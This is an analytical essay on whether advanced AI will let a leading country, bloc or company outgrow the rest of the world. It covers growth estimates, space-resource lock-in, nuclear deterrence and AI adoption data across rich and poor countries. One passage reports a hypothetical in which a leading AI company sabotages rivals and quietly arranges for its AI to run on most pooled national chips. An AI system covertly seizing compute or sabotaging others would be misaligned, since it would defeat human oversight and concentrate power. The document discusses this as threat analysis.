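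A government might make such an effort if a small group had seized power and used obedient AIs to run the state and much of the economy. Davidson thinks it more likely that America and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries, and the existing controls on chip exports are a start. A Chinese-led bloc might do the same to them. He concludes that a bloc with over half of world output could outgrow the rest of the world if it accepted a temporary loss and made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, which is a much narrower claim than the one he began with. Restricting technology this way might also hurt regions that nobody meant to exclude, since a bloc trying to keep robots out of China would have to worry about buyers in Mali reselling them there.

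The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the winners could do the same to the other 25. After seven such rounds, only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first round.

Davidson lists several ways this objection could fail. The members might take the risk anyway, use AI to make binding promises, or share an ideology that no smaller faction could rally around. If the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing, but the point about government doesn't apply to a bloc, which has no common government. On his figures, the United States has almost half of the American-led bloc's output, so it would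 need only one other member, even Australia, to form a majority and outgrow the rest. Canada and Japan would therefore have good reason to ask for guarantees before joining.

### How fast automated factories could multiply

The argument requires growth far faster than any in history. The most detailed estimate of how fast automated industry could grow is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving. Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. He combines these with how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, explains the method.

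With machines doing all the work, output would double roughly every year. If people consumed half of it, compared with the roughly four-fifths Americans consume now, it would double every 20 months. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of total output. Giving up fossil fuels at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. If some tasks still needed people, workers freed from other jobs could do them for a while. With one task in 20 left to people, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

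Binder assumes no new technology, so his economy grows fast but at a steady rate, and a lead doesn't widen by itself. He writes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production. If everyone else followed the same path two years later, this would raise America's share of world output from 25% to 57%, and it would stay there. The table shows America's eventual share for other leads and doubling times. The faster rates come from a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which allows production methods to adapt to robots and gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling.

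| Doubling time | 6-month lead | 1-year lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 29% | 34% | 43% |
| 12 months | 32% | 40% | 57% |
| 8 months | 36% | 49% | 73% |
| 4 months | 49% | 73% | 96% |

A six-month lead isn't enough for a majority at any of these rates. To outgrow the rest of the world with that lead, America would need new technology that made growth even faster, or would have to hold the others back.

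Binder calls a few years of slow diffusion a "rounding error" compared with our uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will happen, but by his own figures, two of those years are enough to take a leading bloc from a quarter of world output to more than half.

The lead would also have to come after the boom was under way. There are few robots and machine tools for making them today, so he expects the economy's first doubling to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Being two years ahead at the start would therefore give much less than a fourfold advantage.

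Countries that start with less don't catch up in Binder's model, as in Latham-Proença's plateau. In a simplified version in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, extra investment in the first robot factories moves a country further along the same path without changing its long-run growth rate. Mali's economy is about a thousandth the size of America's, so if both countries put the same share of income into robot factories on the same day, Mali would stay ten doublings, or about ten years, behind. Binder gets comparable growth rates from the tables of other advanced economies.

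The weak point in Binder's estimate is the premise that machines can do all the work at modest cost. This cannot be tested with tables from 2017, and Binder says that current AI is not close to AGI. If the premise is true, though, his figures are hard to dismiss as science fiction, because they require only more of the machines that factories already use, plus robots to run them.

His figures also help with Davidson's question of whether a single company could outgrow the world. Davidson imagines a company that is the only one with frontier AI, owns $1 trillion of factories and equipment, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it, the company would have to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, and if it doubled every four months, it would have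 less than $5 trillion. Davidson thinks the company would probably fail to overtake the world, though he raised his estimate of its chances after Kokotajlo and others pointed out that its AI might become much more capable before the nine months began.

### Claiming what nobody owns

Even a country with 90% of world output would probably eventually lose its lead. Davidson expects technology to reach ultimate limits, at which point the leader stops growing and the others catch up. The leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to take something others can't copy.

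Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the rest. Suppose that America produces 90% of world output when it becomes possible to build solar collectors throughout the solar system, and that each country claims space resources in proportion to its output, so America gets 90% of them. A century later the adoption lag has fallen to zero and every country has the same technology, but America still has 90% of the energy and therefore about 90% of the output. The gap is permanent even though no country behaved unusually aggressively.

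A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, because other countries would resist if they saw it taking everything. But it might get far more if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, or if it convinced other countries that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson leaves open which of these would happen. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but it is hard to know how well it would restrain a country that produced most of the world's goods.

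Proportional claims would be very bad for poor regions in relative terms. Sub-Saharan Africa, with about 2% of world income, would permanently get about 2% of the solar system, or less if it had fallen further behind by then. Its people could still be extremely rich by present standards, because 2% of the sun's output is at least 20 million times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But they would never again have much influence over anything that depended on relative size.

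Kokotajlo thought even the 2% was optimistic. He agreed that a leader must eventually take territory, on Earth or in space, to stop the others from catching up. But he thought a leader that wanted the stars for itself would keep its best AI and spacecraft and sell only inferior ones. Germany might earn a lot by taxing American factories and still be unable to buy a way into space.

### From a temporary lead to lock-in

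Claims in space are one of several routes to lock-in that William MacAskill describes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The paper uses the definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. In 1960, few people could have predicted whether South Korea or Ghana would be richer in 2020, so their ranking was not locked in. By this definition, a gap between regions could become locked in while incomes everywhere were still changing quickly.

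An AI-driven lead might last even though Britain's didn't. MacAskill argues that earlier powers lost control because their rulers died, later generations had other values, and new inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. Advanced AI might remove all of these causes. A dominant government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the army and police, and store copies in several places. The government could periodically load the original copy to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means.

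A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. Suppose a government can keep itself in power for ten years, uses them to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After four such periods, the government has been in power for 150 years, although at first it could plan for only ten. Similarly, he expects that a small lead in an intelligence explosion could soon become decisive, and that whoever held it would probably try to protect it.

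Lock-in could also happen without a world government. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, its first owner can keep it indefinitely. The most powerful groups at the time of early settlement would get nearly everything if star systems went to whoever claimed them first, and the richest groups would if they were auctioned. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

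He is mainly interested in whose values will last, and he thinks lock-in this century is fairly likely. His argument about institutions depends on AI reliably keeping the goals it was given, which no developer can yet guarantee. It also depends on somebody wanting lock-in and winning the struggle over it. The argument about space rests on fewer assumptions, because ownership that nobody can take away lasts by default.

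AI could also protect poor regions. MacAskill thinks countries might use AIs to enforce treaties that neither side could later break. A leading country could use such a treaty to promise a share of its future income to Mali, and the promise would outlast the government that made it. Mali would need to get this promise early, while the leading country still had some reason to make it.

### Whether anyone would wait to be caught

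Davidson thinks followers might catch up when progress in AI software levels off. Kokotajlo doubts that the leader would let them. He wrote that if the leader expected a rival to have similar AI in six months, it would look for ways to slow the rival down, and a superintelligence with no serious opponents would probably find something effective. In reply to a question from Davidson, he said the same would be true of an American company that was three or six months ahead of other American companies. The company might persuade the government to pool the country's chips in a single project to beat China, and quietly arrange for its own AI to run on most of them.

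Davidson found this plausible but wasn't convinced. He granted that if a leader could hold everyone else back for years, it would have a massive advantage, because suppliers such as ASML could no longer wait for a better offer. They still disagreed about how good AI would be at strategy and persuasion, and there is little evidence either way. Sabotage would also make this a different kind of scenario, since Davidson set out to describe a path to dominance that required no aggression.

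A country that is behind has reasons for sabotage too. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the claim that America won't develop superintelligence alone because China would sabotage the project or threaten to. On one version of this view, the safest path is for both countries to advance slowly together under that threat. China would then stay close to America, and neither would outgrow the other, but a country with no means of sabotage would have no such leverage over either.

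### What nuclear weapons would protect

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that economic size doesn't give a country complete domination over a nuclear power. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet America can't force Russia or North Korea to give up something they care about enough. A nuclear state can resist a country with a much larger economy if it is able to retaliate after an attack and willing to risk war.

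Davidson agreed that he should have discussed this. He replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also have a large technological lead, which would probably let it disable its rivals' nuclear forces at some point.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think it would be extremely difficult for a leading bloc to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, since even a few surviving weapons could destroy cities and nobody could test the plan in advance. In their view, success depends on whether AI advances faster than threatened countries can respond. An industrial explosion would give rivals time to adapt, because they would see new defences going up, but better software for analysing intelligence would be much less visible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, though they expect politics and bureaucracy to slow down even a country with a sudden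 breakthrough.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, agrees with Davidson. He argues that nuclear deterrence has lasted because adding a missile is much cheaper than stopping one. A country with a large lead in AI might cut its defence costs so far that it could stop a missile for less than its rivals pay to add one, while their costs stayed the same. He thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s. His forecast assumes that AI will cut the cost of designing and building military equipment by a factor of ten, which is far from certain because much of that cost is in testing and physical production.

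Deterrence would be less effective against a country that outgrew its rivals without attacking them. Threats of nuclear war are most credible when a state's territory or its government's survival is at stake. The United States might not believe a Russian threat to destroy New York over solar collectors near Mercury, and by the time the collectors endangered Russia, there might be too many to remove.

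Deterrence also doesn't make a country rich. North Korea has kept its independence from far larger economies, but its people are very poor. Most of the countries in danger of being left behind lack even that protection, since none of the nine nuclear powers is in Africa or Latin America.

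## How evenly AI is being adopted so far

The optimists and pessimists disagree partly about whether AI is reaching poor countries, and becoming productive there, faster than earlier technologies did. Economists can already measure this, although nobody can yet observe how superintelligence would spread between countries.

AI has arrived faster than almost any earlier technology. It is much less clear that poor countries will use it as heavily as rich ones do, and they haven't done so with most technologies of the past two centuries.

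### Spindles, tractors and the internet

A country can have a technology and hardly use it, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures arrival and intensity of use separately. The paper covers 25 technologies, from spinning machines (1779) to the internet (1983), in 139 countries.

They start with how much of a technology a country uses each year, such as the number of computers or the tonnes of steel, and fit a curve to its logarithm. In simplified form, the curve is:

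log of use = intensity + β × ln(years since arrival) + allowances for income and general trends

Here β sets how strongly use rises with time. The curve is steep at first and flatter later, because going from one year of use to two adds as much as going from 20 years to 40. If telephone use is still climbing steeply in Kenya when it has nearly levelled off in Britain, Comin and Mestieri would infer that telephones arrived later in Kenya, even if nobody recorded the first one. Once both curves have flattened, the arrival dates hardly affect the levels of use, and any vertical distance left between the curves is a difference in intensity. Allowing for income keeps a country from scoring low merely because its people can afford less of everything.

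(The method assumes that the curves bend in the same way everywhere. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend vary, they found no significant departure from the common shape in 94% of cases.)

On average, a technology arrived in a country 42 years after its invention. The average lag was six years for the internet and 130 for spindles. Once a technology had arrived, the average country used it 47% as intensively as Western countries did, or about 36% if Western countries are excluded from the average.

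Lags and intensities moved in opposite directions over time. Comin and Mestieri fitted a trend to each, and those trends imply the following values for technologies invented in three different years:

| Year of invention | Lag in the West | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1885 | 22 years | 40 years | 40% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

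A technology invented in 1820 reached the rest of the world about 42 years after it reached the West. For one invented in 1983, the lag was only about three years. But once the technology had arrived, the ratio of non-Western to Western intensity of use was less than half as high for the 1983 invention as for the 1820 one.

The trend in intensity is the less certain of the two. It explains only 11% of the variation among non-Western countries, and Comin and Mestieri had to discard about a third of their country-technology pairs because the estimated arrival dates were implausible or imprecise. They also found that a steady decline in intensity fits better than a single drop around 1860, but if there was a single drop, a newer technology needn't do worse than an older one.

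Income per person in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A model of economic growth that includes both trends reproduces about three-quarters of this increase. In the model, the late arrival of technologies accounts for about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, shorter lags narrowed the income gap, but differences in intensity of use widened it by more.

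They then ran the simulation again without any widening of the intensity gap, and the income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. In other words, if poor countries had only been late, the divergence caused by the Industrial Revolution would have been transient and would already be over. (Latham-Proença's adoption model, in which poor countries automate late but completely, resembles this imaginary history more than the real one.)

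Comin and Mestieri treat the 25 technologies in their simulation as typical of all technology, and they don't try to explain why poor countries used them less. Still, the simulation is a good reason not to be reassured by fast arrival alone.

### Phone masts and phone users

AI might not follow the old pattern, because it spreads over networks that already exist. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo repeat the analysis with 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network.

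Their averages are close to the earlier ones, with a lag of 41 years and an intensity of 53%. But they find that the trend in intensity reversed for technologies invented after 1990. Each later year of invention lowered developing countries' relative intensity by about 0.3% up to 1990 and raised it by 1.2% after that. The most recent technology in the study, 4G, arrived after an average of two years, and its estimated intensity is 35% higher in developing countries than in advanced ones.

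If AI continued this reversal, poor countries would have little reason to worry about intensity, but the reversal rests entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G. The data for those technologies measure how many people live within range of a signal, not how much they use it. A farmer who lives near a mast but can't afford a phone counts as much as a banker who is online all day. Usable estimates also exist for only 23 of the 110 countries with data on 2G.

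The same paper also estimates how intensively countries use mobile phones and the internet, without relying on network coverage. The average country's intensity is 43% of the advanced level for mobile phones and 44% for the internet, no higher than for electricity. So Fink and colleagues have good evidence that digital networks arrive quickly, but little evidence that people in poor countries then use them as intensively as people in rich countries do.

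Physical technologies also arrive more slowly than networks. The average lag is 23 years for wind power, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. These figures overstate the delay, because the lag is measured from early prototypes that few people could have bought, but they still suggest that robots might not spread as quickly as 4G did.

Chatbots spread as fast as 4G, or faster. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of generative AI traffic when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Within a month its share was about 25%, and it later settled near 20%. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had about 500 million users a month. The arrival lag was only weeks, so the optimists are right about the speed of arrival, which is half of the dispute.

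### Most users live in poor countries, where most people aren't users

In December 2025, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reported that AI had gained 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% in developing countries. It also reported that in many low-income countries only about 5% of people used AI, compared with two in three in some rich ones.

Both halves can be true because most people live in developing countries. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 22.9% of people aged 15 to 64 in what it calls the Global North used a generative AI product in the first half of 2025, compared with 13.1% in the Global South and 15.1% worldwide. These figures imply that about 80% of working-age people live in the South, and that they make up 69% of users even though they are much less likely to use AI.

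The 5% usage rate in low-income countries barely affects the developing world's 70% share, because these countries have fewer than one in ten of the world's people. At that rate, they would have at most about 3% of the world's AI users. Nearly all users in developing countries live in middle-income ones such as India and Brazil, so the 70% share is almost no guide to AI use in Malawi.

(Microsoft's estimate amounts to about 800 million users in the first half of 2025, well short of 1.2 billion. The larger number presumably includes people who had tried AI at some point and stopped.)

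Seeing whether the gap is closing requires figures from more than one period, and Microsoft has published them for four. Microsoft (2026) gives the regional figures for the first quarter of 2026, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the latest report, gives those for the second.

| Period | North | South | World | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
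| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between them has hardly moved in over a year. According to IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026), use in the North grew at more than double the South's rate in the first quarter of 2026, based on rises of 2.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Because the South started from a lower level, proportional growth was closer, at 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter, use grew by about 5% in both.

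Sicherl's time distance is a third way to measure the gap. The North had already passed 16.2% by the first half of 2025, so the South is at least a year behind. The lag can't be much more than three and a half years, because ChatGPT has only existed for that long. If adoption in the South keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach the North's current level in three to five years.

These lags are very short by historical standards. They aren't getting any shorter, though, as far as one can tell from four readings.

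### A delay or a lower ceiling

A region that is merely late will eventually catch up in its share of users, while a region with a lower ceiling won't. Economists usually describe the share of people who have adopted a technology with an S-shaped curve:

share of users = K / (1 + e^−(a + b × t))

Here t is time, K is the ceiling, a sets when the rise happens and b sets its speed. Early on, use grows by a steady percentage each year. Growth then slows as use nears the ceiling.

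If the South were following the North's curve a few years later, the gap in percentage points would widen for a while, then close as the North levelled off. A widening gap in points therefore doesn't prove that the divergence will last. In that case, however, the ratio of the North's adoption rate to the South's should already be falling, because the North is closer to the ceiling and should slow down first.

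We can check this roughly with Microsoft's figures. If both regions have the same speed b and a ceiling of 70%, about the level of use in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), then the North's rise from 22.9% to 28.8% implies that use in the South should have risen from 13.1% to 17.4%. With a ceiling of 100%, it should have reached 17.0%. Microsoft estimates that it actually reached 16.2%.

This points slightly towards a slower rise or a lower ceiling in the South, but a shortfall of about one percentage point is too small to rely on. The first two periods in the series are half-years and the last two are quarters. Someone who opens a chatbot once every five months will count as a user in any half-year, but may not in a quarter. If such people are more common in the South, the switch to quarters alone would lower its figures relative to the North's.

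The regional averages also combine countries on very different paths. AI use in South Africa was 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, slightly higher than in Japan. In Thailand, it rose from 12.4% to 13.4% in the following quarter, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. That is an increase of 8%, compared with 5% in the North. Microsoft's first *AI Diffusion Report* put use below 10% in some of the least developed countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, and found that the gap was much wider for countries with an income per person below $20,000. Thailand may eventually reach the North's level of use while Malawi levels off below it, and the South's average would not show this difference.

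Language is one obstacle that better AI has already reduced. The first report found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages appear little in training data, even after allowing for income and internet access. In early 2026, use grew quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and Microsoft attributes part of this to models that had become better at Asian languages. Models that are better at Chichewa could likewise increase use in Malawi, where most people speak it, without anyone there having to build anything. But they wouldn't help people without electricity, and the first report estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

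### What counts as a user

Microsoft counts anyone who visited at least one of 19 AI tools during the period, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, a Polish news report. A student who once asked a chatbot for a poem counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. The series therefore measures how many people AI has reached, but not the intensity of use that mattered so much in Comin and Mestieri's history.

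The data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft's own products, with partial coverage of Apple devices, as Newsbeast's *Δύο ταχυτήτων ο πλανήτης στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* explains. Microsoft then adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. In countries where most people go online by phone, the estimate must depend more on these adjustments and less on direct observation. Microsoft acknowledges that no single measure is perfect. (The UAE, which tops the ranking, is also a country where Microsoft has promised to invest $15 billion.)

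China is the largest source of uncertainty in this comparison. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. Microsoft put use in China at 16.4% in early 2026, while official Chinese statistics had earlier given a much higher figure. China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, so if use there is twice Microsoft's estimate, the South's average rises by nearly four percentage points and the gap with the North shrinks by almost a third. The figures for Africa would stay the same.

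The American figure is the best reason not to treat the number of users as a measure of economic benefit. The United States builds most of the leading models, yet it ranked 21st in the second quarter of 2026, with 33% of working-age people using AI, compared with close to 50% in France. It seems unlikely that the French economy is gaining more from AI than the American one. American firms might be using AI far more intensively than French ones, even though a smaller share of Americans use it. Firms in rich countries could likewise be using AI far more intensively than firms in poor ones.

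### From users to output

There is far less evidence on whether AI is raising output. The best-known attempt to compare countries is *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The paper examines how fast 16 industries grew in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

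The study has no data on how much AI each industry used, so it combines two indirect measures. The first is each industry's exposure, or how much AI can help with its workers' tasks, which is high in finance and education and low in farming and construction. The second is each country's score on an IMF index of preparedness for AI, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Denmark scores 0.78 and Nepal 0.35.

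Industries exposed to AI did especially well in well-prepared countries, as we would expect if AI was already raising output. When a country's preparedness was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between countries), its highly exposed industries grew about two percentage points faster relative to its barely exposed ones.

Gambacorta and colleagues then calculate that AI adds 0.6 percentage points more to annual growth in the average advanced economy than in Cambodia, which gains least, and 0.4 points more in the average emerging economy than in Cambodia. The difference between the two groups is only 0.2 points, which would widen the income ratio between them by about 2% if it lasted ten years.

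That calculation gives every country the same improvement in preparedness, so the differences in their gains come entirely from their mix of industries. Luxembourg gains most because it has so many banks, and Norway gains relatively little because it has so much oil. Allowing for actual differences in preparedness would probably widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

But the growth may not have come from AI, since few firms can have reorganised themselves around a technology within a year of its release. Something else, such as high interest rates or the recovery from the pandemic, might have favoured banks, universities and software companies in well-run countries in 2023 and produced the same pattern. The paper also doesn't test whether these industries were already growing faster in such countries before ChatGPT existed. Without that test, the finding is weak evidence about AI's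 effects so far, and more useful as a guide to which economies have the most work that AI could speed up.

The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* agrees on that narrower point. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation of UNDP's report by the agency's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, cites productivity gains of 3% to 5% in finance and less than 1% in agriculture. At those rates, a mainly agricultural economy would gain little even if every farmer used AI.

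These estimates all concern AI that helps people with desk work. If AI could also do physical work, having a large farming and mining sector would no longer limit an economy's gains in the same way, but being unable to afford robots might limit them.

### The World Bank and the UNDP

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* says that developing countries could use AI to make a century's progress in a decade. The UNDP's report seems to reach the opposite conclusion, warning of a "Next Great Divergence", after the one that followed the Industrial Revolution.

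The Bank and the UNDP disagree less about the evidence than their headlines suggest. The Bank's claim is about what could happen if governments quickly improve power, internet connections and skills, while the UNDP describes what will probably happen without those improvements. Schellekens writes that AI's uneven effects risk entrenching old inequalities if they are "unmitigated", and his first steps for mitigating them are to expand electricity, internet access and devices and to teach people basic AI skills.

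He also accepts that AI might let poor countries skip stages of development, for instance through AI tutors or automated diagnosis where there are no specialists. But he thinks the forces driving countries apart will probably prevail. This view is compatible with the Bank's claim that a century of progress in a decade is possible.

The disagreement is therefore about how much governments will manage to do, and how soon. History supports the UNDP here, because poor countries have needed most of the things on both lists for decades and still lack them. In Asia and the Pacific, only one in four city dwellers and fewer than one in five rural people can use the basic functions of a spreadsheet, even though spreadsheets have existed for more than 40 years.

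The UNDP's timetable is also hard to reconcile with its pessimism. The timetable lists expanding electricity, internet access and devices among the tasks for the first 12 months. By Comin and Mestieri's estimate, electricity took an average of 47 years just to arrive in a country. A government can connect some more villages in a year, but if it could connect the whole country that quickly, there would be much less reason to fear another divergence.

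The Bank's best reply is that AI creates a stronger incentive to build power lines, because a village with electricity and a phone signal can now get tutoring, medical advice and farming advice as well as lighting. That should lead to more power lines, but nobody has yet measured whether it does. Statistics on chatbot use can't answer the question, because they show how many people have access, not how much governments are spending to extend it.

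### From chatbots to AI that does the work

The spread of chatbots is good evidence of how quickly a more capable AI model could reach different regions, if its owner were willing to sell it everywhere. The phones, networks and payment systems are already in place, so Comin and Mestieri's average lag of 42 years is no guide to how fast that kind of service would spread.

An AI that ran a port or a hospital would need sensors, machines and digital records, so chatbot use is poor evidence about how much of an economy such an AI would transform. A country could close the gap in chatbot users by 2030 and still have almost none of that infrastructure.

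Use per person could also diverge as AI becomes more capable. A chatbot needs seconds of computing to answer a question, whereas an AI agent may work on a task for hours or days. Lawyers at a New York firm might run thousands of agents at once, while a lawyer in Lilongwe might use the free version of a chatbot on her phone. Microsoft would count each of these lawyers as one user.

Even the short lags in chatbot use would matter if growth became very fast. If AI affected output in the South three to five years later than in the North, the delay would widen the North-South income ratio by less than 11% at 2% annual growth. At 20% annual growth, it would multiply the ratio by 1.7 to 2.5.

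To find out whether the gap in intensity is closing, economists need to know how much AI each country uses per worker, measured by computing power or spending. If the ratio between leading and lagging countries fell for several years while use in the leading countries was still growing, that would be the first good evidence that AI was breaking the pattern of the past two centuries. AI would be repeating the pattern if the ratio of users fell while the ratio of computing per worker rose.

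A second useful series is output per worker in the same industry across countries, for example in Kenyan and British banks. This would remove the effect of one country having more banks, which is the main difference between rich and poor countries in the BIS estimates. The comparison should start several years before 2022 to avoid crediting AI with a trend that was already under way. For physical work, the equivalent would be robots per worker on farms, at ports and on building sites.

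Microsoft's count of users will become more informative when it stops rising in the leading countries, because only then can one tell whether other countries started late or will level off at a lower share. That may not take long, since use in Norway rose only from 45.3% in Microsoft's first report to 48.6% in early 2026. If Norway levels off at around half of its people, a continued rise towards that level in Malawi would show that Malawi had started late, while levelling off at 10% would show that something other than delay was limiting use there.

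## Whether cheap intelligence can overcome weak institutions, infrastructure and politics

If AI use in Malawi levels off far below Norway's, the cause will probably be the same as whatever has held back tractors and telephones there. Poor countries lack some knowledge, such as how to run a cotton mill or where to build a power line, and AI can supply that very cheaply. They also lack the power lines themselves, and some have rulers who would lose office if the country changed. An AI-driven gap is more likely to close if missing knowledge is a larger problem than infrastructure and politics.

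### How fast poor countries were catching up before AI

Economists measure the speed of convergence by the share of the income gap that closes each year. The older rule of thumb is 2%, which closes half the gap in 35 years. They measure the gap in logarithms, so halving it reduces the income ratio to its square root. A ratio of 25, like the one between Britain and Mali, would fall to five.

*The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) explains that the rule comes from comparisons among American states, among economies open to trade, and among countries after allowing for differences such as school enrolment. It never described poor countries in general. When economists in the 1990s compared all countries without such allowances, they found no convergence.

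Convergence did begin around the turn of the century, but slowly. *Converging to Convergence*, by Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You, put it at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015, according to an Economist article excerpted in Center for Global Development's *CGD in the News* (2021). For 2000 to 2019, Patel and colleagues estimated 0.425%. (Some later papers credit them with the 0.7%.)

| Estimate | Gap closed per year | Years to close half |
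|---|---|---|
| Older rule | 2% | 35 |
| Kremer, Willis and You | 0.7% | 99 |
| Patel and colleagues | 0.425% | 170 |

Even this was a big change. American income per person was nearly 30 times India's in 1990 and nine times India's in 2017. The share of low-income countries with negative average growth also fell, from 42% in the 1980s to 16% in the 2000s.

In January 2026, the same economists, Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, published *We Were Wrong About Convergence*. According to the LessWrong essay *Is GDP a kind of factory*, they now think the trend has reversed and poor countries are falling behind again. The essay also reports the writer David Oks's explanation that China's building boom created huge demand for copper, iron ore and soybeans, and that the poor countries exporting them grew quickly until Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The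 End of Convergence* also describes a developing world that is falling behind, with many countries having no clear way to industrialise.

VoxEU's *It's too soon for optimism about convergence* had warned that the evidence was weak and covered a very short period. The 2021 paper itself showed that low-income countries' lead in growth over rich ones had shrunk from 1.5 percentage points in the 2000s to 0.65 in the 2010s.

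If Oks is right, much of the convergence came from high prices for raw materials, not from better institutions or better use of technology. AI would then have to start convergence, which is harder than speeding up convergence already under way.

### The same machines in different hands

In 1987 the economic historian Gregory Clark published *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, a study of cotton mills around 1910. Mills in many countries used similar machines, often from the same English manufacturers. Yet one worker in New England did as much work as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German ones, or nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China. Output per worker was lower in Bombay mainly because mills there assigned many more people to the same number of spindles and looms.

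Clark thought that differences in technology, management and training didn't explain the gap. He attributed it to local culture, which explains little. Other historians have blamed managers, or workers who resisted tending more machines because some of them would lose their jobs. AI would help most if managers didn't know how to organise a mill, and less if they knew but the workers refused to tend more machines.

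The pattern extends well beyond cotton. Imam and Temple compare countries with the United States on capital, human capital (mainly schooling) and total factor productivity. For each measure, they divide countries into four groups, using cut-offs fixed in 1975, and count how many move between groups every five years from 1960 to 2015. A country in the lowest group takes an average of 16 years to leave it for capital, 32 years for human capital and 44 years for productivity.

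A country in the lowest productivity group has an 11.4% chance of leaving it in any five-year period, which implies an average wait of about 44 years (five divided by 0.114). For the lowest group by income per person, the chance is only 5.7% and the average wait is 88 years. Imam and Temple warn that these figures aren't forecasts for any particular country, since they average over wars, debt crises and ordinary times.

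Poor countries have been much better at acquiring machines than at using them well. Tractors in sub-Saharan Africa, for instance, often stood idle because farmers couldn't get fuel, credit or repairs. The LessWrong essay cites a study by McQuinn and Whelan in which countries' ratios of capital to output converge at about 7% a year, which closes half the gap in ten years. The essay treats this as vindicating the theory that poor countries catch up, but it is equally good evidence that a shortage of machines wasn't the main thing holding them back.

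A country can have plenty of money and still struggle to diversify its economy. Saudi Arabia has a $941 billion sovereign wealth fund and has tried to diversify through ten development plans, but oil still accounts for 43% of its GDP. The fund's shares in Uber and Newcastle United may pay dividends, but they don't give Saudis experience running factories. Proenca therefore thinks poor countries should help their own firms acquire AI-enhanced machines instead of relying on shares in frontier AI companies. But a Malian fund that owned such shares would still receive some income if Mali's factories failed.

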